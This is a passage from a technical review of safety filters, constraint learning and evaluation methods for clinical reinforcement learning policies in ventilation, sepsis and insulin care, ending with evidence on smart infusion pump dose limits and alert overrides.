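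The thesis shows how often each policy chose each setting for test patients. The policy with the filter in its Q-function used 18 pairs of oxygen and PEEP bins and four tidal-volume bins. Since $18\times4=72$, these must be exactly the permitted ones, so we can calculate how far the other decisions complied. The last column is a range because the published counts don't show all three settings together.

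| Decisions | Permitted oxygen and PEEP | Permitted tidal volume | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 66% | 81% | 48–66% |
| Q-learning without a filter | 71% | 82% | 53–71% |
| Q-learning, filter in the Q-function | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without a filter, Q-learning broke the guideline about as often as the clinicians did. (Clinicians were still adopting the guideline when the hospital collected these records.)

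Filtering the finished policy did not achieve full compliance. This filter sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest. If the policy puts all its probability on one forbidden combination, nothing remains to rescale, and the software imitates clinicians instead, without a filter. By the counts above, this would happen in 29% to 47% of decisions, and clinicians often broke the guideline. The mask of Nambiar and colleagues avoids this problem by taking the permitted option with the next-highest Q-value. The ventilation study therefore doesn't show how such a mask would compare with filtering during training.

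### Value and effective sample size

With either filter, deterministic Q-learning, which always picks the combination with the highest value, did better than the clinicians according to fitted Q evaluation. Filtering the Q-function gave a significantly higher value than filtering the finished policy (p < 0.001). We would expect this from the example of A and B, but the unusual fallback could also explain it. The p-value is probably too small, because the 20 test results used to compute it come from reshuffling the same patients. The compliant policies scored slightly below the unfiltered one, a drop that den Hengst and colleagues describe as limited.

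Importance sampling could not confirm the advantage over clinicians. The effective sample size was close to zero for all three deterministic policies, and two of them had no usable estimate. With so small an effective sample, a third method, which combines importance sampling with fitted Q evaluation, depends entirely on fitted Q evaluation. Policies that chose actions at random, favoring those with higher values, had larger effective samples. With the same filter, these policies and a policy that imitated clinicians had about the same estimated value as the clinicians. The evidence that a compliant policy would save more lives than clinicians therefore comes only from fitted Q evaluation.

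Den Hengst also tried to teach the policy four limits on the patient's state, including an oxygen saturation of at least 88% and a blood pH between 7.2 and 7.5. A filter can't enforce these, because many patients already break them when ventilation starts. Instead, training added a *shaping reward* at each step:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the share of the four limits that the patient meets, multiplied by a weight $c$, and is zero at the end of treatment. Improving from two limits to three earns a positive reward, and slipping back costs about as much. When these rewards are discounted and added up, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the patient's condition at the start. Shaping of this kind can speed up learning, but it cannot change which policy is best, so it doesn't enforce the limits even on average.

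The shaping rewards did not help in the experiment. The estimated value generally fell as $c$ rose, and it fell sharply at $c=6$. Den Hengst attributes this to the size of the shaping rewards, calculating that they could total 120 over a treatment, more than the 100 points for survival. But if the terms cancel as the formula requires, their total can't exceed 6 in size. Errors in the learned values, or software that departs from the formula, are likelier causes. There was also little left to teach, since patients already met 97.8% of the limits on average.

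### Estimating the value of the combined system

Patients receive the filtered recommendations, so an evaluation has to use the filtered policy's probabilities, $\pi_c(a|s)$. Suppose a policy gives three drugs probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the filter forbids the first. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the other two probabilities become 67% and 33%. If the clinician had a 40% probability of choosing the second drug and gave it to this patient, that decision multiplies the patient's importance weight by $0.67/0.40$, or about 1.7. Using the unfiltered probability would give a factor of 0.5, and the estimate would describe the unfiltered policy, which nobody plans to use. Fitted Q evaluation also has to use the filtered policy's choices.

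A hard filter also reduces the number of patients who contribute to the evaluation, because a single forbidden decision by a clinician gives the whole record a weight of zero. In the ventilation study, each patient had about 16 decisions, and at most 66% of clinicians' decisions were compliant. If compliance were independent from one decision to the next, about 0.17% of patients, or about 4 of the 2,100 in a test set, would have a fully compliant record. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians often leave the settings unchanged for hours. But the evaluation will always lose some patients if the filter forbids what clinicians commonly do.

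Projection can also leave the ratio of probabilities without a useful value. If many proposed doses exceed a maximum of 3.0 units, the filtered policy gives exactly 3.0 units much of the time, while clinicians' doses may be spread over a continuous range and almost never equal 3.0. The evaluator can then group doses into bins, which treats different doses as equal, or rely on a model.

Zhao recommends reporting several estimates of value, along with the effective sample size, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. An informative baseline for a filtered policy is the same filter applied to a policy that imitates clinicians, as in the ventilation study. If the filtered learned policy does no better than this baseline, any benefit may come from the guideline alone.

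Developers of filtered policies often report that 100% of recommendations satisfied the rules. A working filter guarantees this result as long as there is always a permitted option. The result is worth checking as a software test, but it doesn't show whether patients do better, or even whether the software represents the rules correctly.

In the ventilation study, for example, the fully compliant policy never used any of the three highest PEEP bins, because none of the 72 permitted combinations includes them. Yet the original guideline calls for a PEEP of 18 to 24 at 100% oxygen. These settings were probably excluded because the highest oxygen bin covers a wide range and the software checked the whole bin as if it were near the lower end. When oxygen was in the highest bin, clinicians chose one of the three highest PEEP bins in 9% of decisions. Den Hengst presents the policy's avoidance of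 extreme settings as a reason for doctors to trust it, but the filter seems to have blocked what the guideline recommends for the patients who need the most oxygen.

### Staying close to the current setting

A filter can also limit how much a setting changes, as the insulin layer of Zhang and colleagues does. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, applied such a limit to ventilation in patients with severe COVID-19. Their policies choose a PEEP and oxygen bin every hour. A *greedy* policy may choose any bin. A *king-knight* policy may move either setting only one step up or down, and may stop ventilation only from certain settings. If the patient is not on a ventilator, it may make any choice.

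The restriction prevents sudden jumps, which could harm an unstable patient, but it also delays necessary increases. Raising oxygen from the lowest bin (21–40%) to the highest (80–100%) takes three hourly steps. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this delay, clinicians can sometimes do better than the restricted policy.

They also added the restriction after training, so the values were learned as if the policy could move freely between settings. Suppose a patient is on low oxygen and may soon deteriorate. Waiting looks safe if the policy can go straight to the highest setting when needed, but under the restriction it can't. Training with the restriction would favor raising the oxygen earlier.

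Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models and evaluated a greedy and a restricted policy from each, 138,240 in all. The reward combined changes in oxygenation and carbon dioxide removal with final outcomes such as death and length of stay. Nobody knows the right balance between these parts, so the researchers trained models with six weightings. They used *cross off-policy evaluation*, which requires a policy trained under one weighting to perform well under the other five too. Of 17,182 policies that did well at first, 9,635 (56%) passed. The published counts combine greedy and restricted policies, so they don't show whether the restriction helped.

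A policy that passes under every weighting is less likely to be exploiting one arbitrary choice of reward. But all six estimates come from the same records, so an error in the data can distort all of them. The test set had only about 335 admissions, so some of the 138,240 candidates would look good by chance, and changing the weights does not add patients. One model scored in the top tenth and had only positive results, yet its values were strongly biased against combining a PEEP of 10–14 with 80–100% oxygen. The researchers found this only by looking at the values for each setting.

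### Records with altered timing

The records can also make an evaluation too optimistic. Staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most researchers convert the records to equal intervals before training, as den Hengst did with four-hour windows. Frost, Vaidya and Harris reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026). They found that 43 had similarly resampled their data and 45 had evaluated their policies only on historical records.

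Resampling records into fixed intervals can make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a nurse measures a glucose of 250 mg/dL at 10:05 and increases the insulin at 10:19. Software then averages the records over two-hour intervals and pairs each interval's dose with the previous interval's glucose. The increase now appears to respond to glucose between 8:00 and 10:00, and the reading of 250 appears to result from the increase. In intensive care records, Frost and colleagues found that more than 70% of insulin changes that followed a high or low reading shared an interval with that reading, so they could be reversed in this way. Averaging can also hide a dangerous value. Readings of 60 and 140 become 100, so a filter or a compliance rate based on the averages would miss the low one.

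To measure the effect on treatment, Frost and colleagues simulated a trial of 30 patients with type 1 diabetes. A trained program acted as a competent clinician and adjusted insulin at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers kept one copy of the records unchanged, split the decisions in another into 10-minute steps, and grouped those in the remaining copies into intervals of two or four hours. They trained three algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, 50 times each on every version and tested the policies on patients outside the training group.

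Policies trained on the unchanged records did best. With records grouped into four-hour intervals, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician, and some scored up to 60% lower than they had with unchanged records. Fitted Q evaluation did not detect this failure, because on the grouped records it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions on the unchanged records were reasonably accurate.

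The trial did not include a filter, but the same error could affect a filtered policy evaluated on grouped records. The size of the effect may differ in hospitals. The simulated decisions were 65 minutes apart on average, so a four-hour interval merged three or four of them. Their timing did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas real clinicians return sooner to a patient who is getting worse.

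Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original timing and discounting by the time that has actually passed. If $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision, the learning target with a filter would be

$$r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\max_{a'\in A_F(s')}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ includes all rewards collected, with discounting, before that decision.

### Computing a probability with COOL-MC

A developer who has a complete model of how patients change can compute a policy's exact value under that model instead of estimating it by sampling. COOL-MC, a program that combines reinforcement learning with formal verification, does this computation. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies it to a sepsis benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records. The benchmark has 716 clinical conditions, 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and a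 fitted probability for each change of condition.

Once a policy has fixed the treatment for every condition, only chance determines what happens next. The result is a Markov chain, and the probability of survival from each condition satisfies

$$x_s=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,\pi(s))\,x_{s'}$$

with $x=1$ for survival and $x=0$ for death. A small example from the paper shows how this works. From the starting condition, a treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate condition with probability 0.7. Patients in the intermediate condition survive with probability 0.8. Survival from the start is therefore $0.3+0.7\times0.8=0.86$.

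The trained sepsis policy had a survival probability of 0.8751. The program also calculated that this probability ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751 across all possible policies in this model. The trained policy was therefore optimal, but its training had almost guaranteed this. It first learned to copy an optimal policy that the software had calculated from the same model. During further training, a shield replaced every suboptimal choice with an optimal one, but it did not enforce any clinical limit. The final calculation of the survival probability used the policy's own choices without the shield, so the policy had not become dependent on it.

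The calculation is exact only for the fitted model. Suppose the 0.8 in the small example came from 20 patients, 16 of whom survived. A 95% confidence interval for that probability runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, so survival from the start could be anywhere between 0.71 and 0.94. The sepsis model has about 17,900 pairs of condition and treatment, which is more than the number of patients. Each patient contributes several decisions, but many pairs will still have little data. The probabilities also reflect how doctors chose treatments between 2001 and 2012. If doctors gave a treatment mainly to sicker patients in ways the 716 conditions don't capture, the model may make the treatment look more harmful than it is. The figure of 0.8751 doesn't account for any of these sources of error. Gross stresses that the benchmark should not guide medical practice.

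Developers can still use formal verification to check properties that an average score doesn't measure. For example, Gross found that under any policy in the model, at least 52.7% of patients pass through a condition in the lowest quarter for blood pressure, so no policy could meet a hard limit that excluded those conditions. Developers could also check how often a policy withholds vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure.

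To verify a policy together with a filter, a developer would use the filtered choice in the chain. This is straightforward if the filter needs only the current condition. But COOL-MC requires policies without memory, so for a filter like the king-knight restriction, the state would also need to include the previous treatment. With 25 possible previous treatments, 716 conditions could become as many as 17,900 states.

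Gross also found that in 93.4% of states, the trained policy's most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, ahead of any measurement of the patient's current condition. The policy may have learned mainly to continue or adjust the last dose. That works in the model, where past doses and the patient's condition are closely related, but it could fail in a hospital where doctors dose differently.

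## Where the limits come from and when they are wrong

A filter enforces a limit whether or not the limit is correct. In the ventilation study, for example, the coded guideline seems to have blocked high pressures that the original guideline recommends. Developers take limits from guidelines, expert panels or data, and each source introduces its own kinds of error.

### From a guideline sentence to a test

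The metformin rule is easy to program because the label specifies a measurement and a number. Most clinical guidance is less exact. For example, giving high-dose vasopressors before enough fluid violates one of the sepsis rules that Liang and colleagues used. To program this rule, a developer has to decide which doses are high, how much fluid is enough and which fluid counts.

Suppose the test requires 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, so an 80 kg woman needs 2,400 mL. She receives 1,500 mL in the emergency department and 1,000 mL in intensive care, and her doctor then starts a high dose of vasopressor, which follows the guideline. But if the software reads only the intensive care record, it finds 1,000 mL and counts a violation. A filter with this test would withhold the vasopressor until she had received another 1,400 mL, which she may not tolerate.

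Some of the violations that Liang and colleagues counted among clinicians' decisions may therefore come from errors in the tests rather than in the treatment, and the violation rate alone does not distinguish the two.

### What experts can write down

For many decisions in sepsis, experts don't agree on a correct dose, so the four hazards that Festor and colleagues looked for in the AI Clinician's recommendations cover only plainly dangerous treatment. Clinicians refined the hazard definitions over several rounds, but the tests could use only data that the database contained.

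| Concern | Main measurement in the test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Mean arterial pressure (MAP) below 55 mmHg | Doctors have no agreed threshold for low pressure |
| Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | Some patients need high pressure, for example after a brain injury |
| Untreated lack of fluid | MAP at most 55, central venous pressure (CVP) at most 5 | CVP is a poor proxy for fluid volume |
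| Too much fluid | CVP at least 15, more than 10 L of fluid retained | The same proxy, with no clear threshold for excess |

Because the blood pressure thresholds are disputed, Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison of the policy with clinicians over a range of values. This works for a comparison, because the result may be the same at every threshold, but a filter at the bedside has to use a single threshold.

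The caveat about brain injury is more serious. After bleeding around the brain, arteries can narrow and deprive brain tissue of blood, and doctors may deliberately raise the patient's blood pressure to compensate. A filter that blocked the highest vasopressor dose whenever MAP exceeded 95 would prevent this treatment.

Festor and colleagues also trained a model to identify which patients received hazardous treatment. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, perhaps because they seemed well otherwise. Excessive vasopressor doses were more common in sicker patients, and staff may have left some of them on a high dose by mistake. If these explanations are right, the tests label both deliberate judgements and oversights as hazardous.

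### Harm from withholding treatment

Two of the four hazards consist of giving too little treatment. Untreated low blood pressure accounts for about 70% of the clinicians' hazardous decisions. A list of forbidden drugs and maximum doses would catch none of these decisions, because they involve no forbidden drug or excessive dose.

A filter can prevent omissions by removing the option to do nothing. When MAP is below 55, the filter could remove every combination that has no vasopressor and almost no fluid. For a continuous dose, it could set a minimum dose. Such a limit is riskier than a prohibition because it forces treatment on patients, including those near the end of life who have declined it.

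If the policy makes decisions every four hours and blood pressure falls ten minutes after one, the filter checks nothing until the next. A limit on failing to act therefore needs a trigger that starts a new decision when the patient's condition changes. The metformin mask had a related gap, because it blocked new prescriptions but could not stop an existing one.

### Inferring limits from clinicians' decisions

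Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, argue that fixed thresholds ignore how much a particular patient can tolerate. They infer the limits from records instead. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* starts with a reward and a set of expert decisions, and looks for the constraint that would explain them. The usual model gives a course of treatment $\tau$ the probability

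$$p(\tau)\propto e^{R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{I}(\tau)$$

where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward and $\mathbb{I}(\tau)$ is 1 if it respects the hidden limits and 0 if it does not. If a treatment appears to earn a high reward and clinicians still avoid it, the method infers that it is forbidden.

This requires examples of forbidden treatment, which the records do not label. Fang and colleagues first train a model to imitate both the clinicians' decisions and the patients' responses. They use the model to generate courses of treatment with unusually high reward, and label these as violations. They then train a second network, which takes the patient's history as input, to give high scores to the generated courses and low scores to the recorded ones. Finally, they train a policy to keep this learned score under a threshold.

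The labelling step assumes that nobody can safely do better than the clinicians. The method therefore learns to avoid any better course of treatment the model generates, and it learns to count undertreatment as safe if clinicians routinely undertreat some group of patients. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume optimal demonstrations, and *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, makes the same criticism of inverse methods in general.

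In sepsis, a standard algorithm without constraints recommended more than 0.75 µg/kg/min of vasopressor in 7.4% of decisions, compared with 2.3% for clinicians. Another algorithm, which used the learned cost, never exceeded 0.75. But its highest dose was 0.11, near the bottom of the range that Fang and colleagues call typical, 0.1 to 0.2. This policy would undertreat anyone who needed even a moderately high dose, although they say it is not overly conservative.

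They also tested a handwritten cost function, which penalised vasopressor doses above 1 µg/kg/min and fluid volumes above 2,000 mL in four hours. The resulting policy gave almost no vasopressor, at most 0.0011 µg/kg/min, and they concluded that the handwritten limits were unsuitable. But those limits permit any vasopressor dose up to 1 µg/kg/min, so the near-zero doses must come from the training. A filter with the same threshold would have left a dose of 0.5 µg/kg/min unchanged.

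The published figures for the learned cost also conflict. The root-mean-square difference from the clinicians' vasopressor doses was 1.13 for the constrained policy and 0.32 for a policy that gave no drugs. If the constrained policy never gave more than 0.11, and both figures use the same units and patients, its difference could be no more than $0.32+0.11=0.43$.

The evidence on survival is weak. Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors and selected the half whose recorded doses were closest to the policy's. In that half, 60.0% had survived, compared with 58.9% when they used the same algorithm without a cost. Sicker patients receive more vasopressor, so a policy that gives little of it will resemble the care of healthier patients whether or not the policy helps. Among the ten policies compared, theirs had the highest estimated value under weighted importance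 sampling and the lowest under a method that combines importance sampling with a learned model.

Work on robots shows that inferred limits can also depend on the system being controlled. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car driving through a forest. A skilled driver avoids the trees and also every position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. Her drives therefore look the same whether her rule is "don't hit a tree" or "don't enter a state from which you must hit one". The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, inverse methods learn the second rule. That rule depends on the car, since worse brakes make a crash inevitable from more states. Limits inferred from one hospital's records could similarly depend on its equipment and staff, and be too strict or too lax elsewhere.

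Records of safe treatment also contain few examples of recovery from danger. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) proposes a method that assesses the safety of states the experts never visited and learns to return to safer ones. The method still relies on the experts having behaved safely.

### Treatments that lead to a dead end

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, learn from deaths instead of treating clinicians as a model. A *medical dead-end* is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. To estimate the risk of reaching one, they use a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The optimal action value $Q_D(s,a)$ then satisfies

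$$-Q_D(s,a)=p_{\text{dead-end}}+p_{\text{immediate}}+p_{\text{later}}$$

The three terms are the probabilities that treatment $a$ leads to a dead-end, to immediate death, or first to some other state and later to death despite the best possible treatment. The sum is the lowest achievable risk of death after $a$. Fatemi and colleagues use it to cap the probability with which a policy may choose the treatment:

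$$\pi(a|s)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead-end, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

The policy may still choose the dangerous treatment under this cap, so it is not a hard limit. The cap can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose there are only two treatments, and the lowest achievable risks of death after them are 80% and 30%. The caps on the probability of choosing them are then 20% and 70%. These probabilities must add up to 100%, but the caps add up to only 90%, so no policy can satisfy both, although the second treatment is clearly better. A policy that always picks the same treatment in a given state meets the cap only if that treatment's risk is zero. At a true dead-end every cap is zero, so no treatment is permitted.

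In their sepsis study, Fatemi and colleagues used the estimates to raise warnings. One network estimated the risk of death and another estimated the chance of recovery. The researchers trained both on MIMIC-III records and tested them on 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. A patient received a red flag if, across the 25 treatments, the median estimated risk of death was at least 25% and the median estimated chance of recovery was at most 75%.

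Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before death, it identified 2.7% of these patients as being in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If the 48-hour rates applied to the whole test group, the method would have flagged about 8 patients who died and 5 who survived. Nobody survives a dead-end by definition, so the flags on survivors would be wrong, and a red flag therefore shows high risk, not that treatment is futile.

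Problems in the records also affect the estimates. "Death" includes cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment, so the care that came before such decisions can look lethal. If every value starts at −1, any treatment missing from the data keeps that value and looks like a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues warn that nobody should use the flags alone to deny treatment. If doctors withdrew care because of a flag, the resulting death would appear in the records to confirm it.

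Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average in the cap with conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Every course of treatment ends in −1 or 0, so if the risk of death is $p$, the exact cap becomes

$$1-\min(1,\,p/\alpha)$$

With $\alpha=10\%$, a 5% risk gives a cap of 50%, and any risk of 10% or more gives a cap of zero. In the sepsis records, 13.5% of patients died, so an exact version of this rule would forbid every treatment for many patients.

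The new method was better than the original at distinguishing survivors from patients who died, with an area under the curve of 0.79 instead of 0.66 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Most of this gain did not depend on the worst-case measure, because adding the conservative Q-learning penalty to the original method already gave 0.77. Warnings came about 10 hours earlier on average, but they also came earlier for survivors, so some of the extra warning time comes from earlier false alarms.

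### Rare treatments

A simpler way to derive limits from data is to forbid whatever clinicians seldom did. In ICU-Sepsis, the benchmark that Alif and colleagues studied, only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of condition and treatment occurred more than 20 times. A limit based on this threshold would forbid the other 87%. Clinicians would often break it, since the policy that imitates them chooses at least one rare treatment in 48% of stays.

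We cannot tell from the records whether this limit would help patients. A treatment may be rare because it is dangerous or because few patients need it. Survival under the clinicians' policy would be 42% if every rare treatment led to death, 78% if rare treatments worked as well as the average common one, and 89% if they were as beneficial as the data allow. The best policy restricted to common treatments reaches 88%.

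### When two limits leave nothing

Festor and colleagues name further hazards that a complete system should cover, including fluid boluses for patients with congestive heart failure. Suppose a developer adds a rule against these boluses to a filter that already requires a lack of fluid to be treated. The records contain only the total volume for each four-hour period, so the software cannot recognise a bolus, and the developer forbids all fluid for patients with heart failure.

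A man with heart failure and sepsis has a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 50 and a central venous pressure (CVP) of 4. The system offers 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The rule against leaving a lack of fluid untreated removes the 5 combinations without fluid, and the heart failure rule removes the other 20, leaving none.

The software could follow a ranking of the limits. If lack of fluid ranks above heart failure, the software drops the heart failure rule, and all 20 combinations with fluid become available, including the largest doses. A better version would choose the smallest amount of fluid. A ranking gives a quick and consistent answer, but it treats mild and severe heart failure alike.

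The software could also fall back on a default treatment, such as a small amount of fluid with a low dose of vasopressor. A default is always available, but here any default breaks one of the rules. The software should record the violation instead of reporting full compliance.

The third response is to refer the decision to a clinician. A doctor can examine the man's heart with ultrasound. She can also give 100 mL of fluid slowly and watch the effect, which is not among the 25 options. But a patient with a MAP of 50 cannot wait long, so it is probably safest to call the doctor urgently and use a default until she responds.

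*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a system, tested on simulated patients, that combines a rule-based safety check with referral to experts. The system asks an expert when five networks disagree strongly about the value of treatments. This trigger may miss a conflict between rules, because all five networks may agree on a treatment that the rules forbid. The software therefore also has to check whether the rules leave any treatment available.

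Developers can find many conflicts in advance by applying all the rules to past patients and counting how often they rule out every treatment option. In this example, the best repair is a test that distinguishes a bolus from a slow infusion, because the two rules would then no longer conflict.

### Missing and outdated measurements

When a measurement is missing, the software cannot determine whether a rule applies. Measuring central venous pressure (CVP) requires a catheter in a large vein, which many patients do not have. If the software treats a missing CVP as normal, the rule against leaving a lack of fluid untreated never protects these patients. If it treats a missing CVP as low, the rule requires giving all of them fluid whenever their blood pressure is low.

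The cautious assumption also depends on the rule: a low CVP for a rule against giving too little fluid, and a high CVP for a rule against giving too much. Assuming the worst for every rule produces more conflicts. A patient with low blood pressure, no CVP measurement and unknown heart function would have no permitted option, just like the man with heart failure.

An outdated measurement can be harder to notice. Liang and colleagues' model replaces a missing value with a mixture of the last reading and the average for all patients:

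$$\hat y=\xi\,y_{\text{last}}+(1-\xi)\,\mu$$

The weight $\xi$ shrinks as the reading gets older, which moves the estimate toward the average. This is sensible for predicting outcomes, but a filter should use the original reading and its age instead. Suppose a patient's last MAP was 50, the average is 77 and the weight has fallen to 0.8. The estimate is then 55.4, so a rule for pressures below 55 stops applying although nobody has measured an improvement.

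The same three responses are available. A ranking determines which assumption to use, and a default can protect the patient for a while if some treatment is acceptable at every plausible value. Referral is more useful here than in a true conflict because a new measurement may settle the question. The doctor can usually wait for a blood test before deciding on metformin, but staff should repeat a low blood pressure reading immediately.

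### Strict limits and exceptions

Strict limits are attractive because a policy trained only with penalties still exceeds a limit when the predicted benefit outweighs the penalty, as the retrained AI Clinician did, and that prediction may be wrong.

But a strict limit can harm patients who need the forbidden treatment. Let $q$ be the share of blocked decisions in which the treatment was right, $B$ the average harm of blocking it in those cases, and $H$ the average harm that blocking prevents in the others. The limit does more good than harm if

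$$(1-q)H>qB$$

If 10% of patients who receive the highest vasopressor dose at a MAP above 95 need it, blocking the dose is worthwhile only when losing it harms each of them less than nine times as much as the excess harms each of the others. For starting metformin at an eGFR below 30, the harm from blocking, $B$, is usually small because doctors can choose another drug. But withholding the vasopressor dose from a patient with narrowed brain arteries could cause a stroke. The share of patients who need the dose, $q$, also varies between wards, so a limit that works in general intensive care may be harmful in a neurological unit.

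Developers can write known exceptions into the rule, such as a higher pressure limit after a brain injury, much as the adapted insulin limits allowed for differences in sensitivity. Each exception needs a reliable entry in the patient's record. The filter blocks necessary treatment if the diagnosis is missing and allows an excessive dose if the diagnosis is out of date.

No list of exceptions will be complete, so someone must be able to override the filter. Zhao suggests that clinical systems may need both limits on individual actions and clinician authority. The software could enforce the limit on every recommendation, but a doctor who knows why her patient is different could still order a treatment outside the limit and record the reason.

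## Limits at the bedside: pumps, insulin systems and clinicians

Hospitals already use some dose limits that staff can override and others that they cannot. A *smart* infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein and compares each rate a nurse enters with a *drug library*, the hospital's list of limits for each drug and type of ward. Nothing in this check is learned. If the rate breaks a *soft limit*, the pump shows a warning, and the nurse can confirm the rate. If it breaks a *hard limit*, the pump will not deliver the drug at that rate. Some pumps also warn of a large change from the current rate, much as Zhang and colleagues' insulin layer limits the change between consecutive doses.

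A pump's hard limit rejects a forbidden dose, whereas projection replaces it with the nearest permitted one. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026), a study of five units in Bogotá, reports an attempt to give midazolam, a sedative, at 200 mg an hour when the hard limit was 15. If the nurse meant 2.00 and missed the decimal point, projection would have delivered 15 mg an hour, more than seven times the intended dose. Because the pump rejected the entry, the nurse had to check the number again.

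### How nurses respond to warnings

The largest count of pump alerts comes from Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*. They work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer, and analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The percentages in the table come from their total counts.

| Type of alert | Number of alerts | Nurse overrode it | Nurse changed or stopped the infusion |
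|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 290,000 | Not possible | 100% |
| Soft limit | 1,257,000 | 94% | 6% |
| Large change in rate | 2,575,000 | 98% | 2% |

Hard limits produced 7% of the alerts but 68% of what Souza and colleagues call "good catches", alerts after which staff changed the programme. The share is high partly because every hard-limit alert counts as a good catch by definition. The records don't show how many of the original doses would have harmed anyone.

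The override rates are also hard to interpret, because nurses may have stopped reading the warnings or the limits may be too tight for ordinary care. For example, a nurse who raises a vasopressor dose in steps while watching the blood pressure can trigger a warning at each step, and she is right to override them. A few patients can also account for most of the warnings. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) describes a neonatal intensive care unit where one infant's midazolam and hydromorphone infusions set off 827 alerts in a month, three-quarters of the unit's total.

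Over three years and about 370,000 infusion starts, the pumps in that unit blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some at up to 29 times the permitted dose. Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of these attempts. Fifteen were real discrepancies, and in the other five the nurse was probably running the pump fast to fill the tubing.

Soft maximums led nurses to cancel or reprogramme 2,093 infusions, 13 times as many as the hard maximums blocked. Nurses overrode the other 8,075 soft warnings. Making every soft maximum hard would have blocked any mistakes among those 8,075, but also every higher dose that a baby needed. Many of these doses were only 20% to 50% above the soft maximum and well below the hard one, so a hospital that uses both kinds can set its pumps to refuse only doses that are almost certainly wrong.

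### Errors that the library cannot catch

A pump can check a dose only if the nurse selects the drug from the library. In *basic mode*, the nurse enters a rate without naming the drug, and the pump applies no drug limits. Staff used basic mode for 4% of infusions in Souza and colleagues' data, 13% in the neonatal unit and 34% in Bogotá, where the library was in its first year.

Basic mode also lets nurses bypass a hard limit. In Bogotá, the maximum for noradrenaline, a vasopressor, was 0.8 µg/kg/min, and the blocked attempts ranged from 0.9 to 280. An entry of 280 must be a mistake, but 0.9 could be a deliberate choice for a patient in severe shock. A nurse can give 0.9 by switching to basic mode, but then the pump won't stop an entry of 280. It would be safer to let a senior doctor raise one limit for one patient and leave the rest of the check in place.

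The library may be incomplete. Only 60% of the entries in the neonatal library had a hard maximum. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018) observed 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts, 640 of them on smart pumps. The library had no suitable entry for a third of those 640. Staff used the library for 356 (56%) and chose the wrong entry in six cases.

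Lyons and colleagues found errors in 10.3% of infusions with smart pumps and 10.8% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dose limits don't address most of these errors. For instance, some patients received a fluid nobody had prescribed, and others received a drug at a rate that differed from the prescription, which the pump will accept if the rate is within the permitted range. The study's protocol, *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, cites an earlier hospital survey that found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs. The survey's researchers estimated that smart pumps on their own would have prevented one of these errors.

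Hard limits can still prevent a few very large overdoses without visibly changing the overall error rate. Observers in the English study looked at infusions that were already running, so they could not see errors that a pump had stopped at the start. Extreme overdoses are also too rare for a study of this size to detect reliably. At the neonatal unit's rate of 160 in 370,000, one would expect 0.3 blocked attempts in 640 infusions.

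### Stopping insulin when glucose is low

Infusion pumps enforce limits on the treatment. The best randomised trial evidence for a limit on the patient's state comes from insulin pumps, where the rule is also fixed rather than learned. When a glucose sensor reads 70 mg/dL or less, the pump sounds an alarm, and if the user does not respond, it stops delivering insulin for up to two hours. Because the pump does this by default, it can act while the user is asleep, whereas a soft limit on an infusion pump requires a nurse to decide before anything happens.

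In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes to three months with or without this rule. Both groups wore a pump and a sensor. All participants had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during an earlier two-week trial period.

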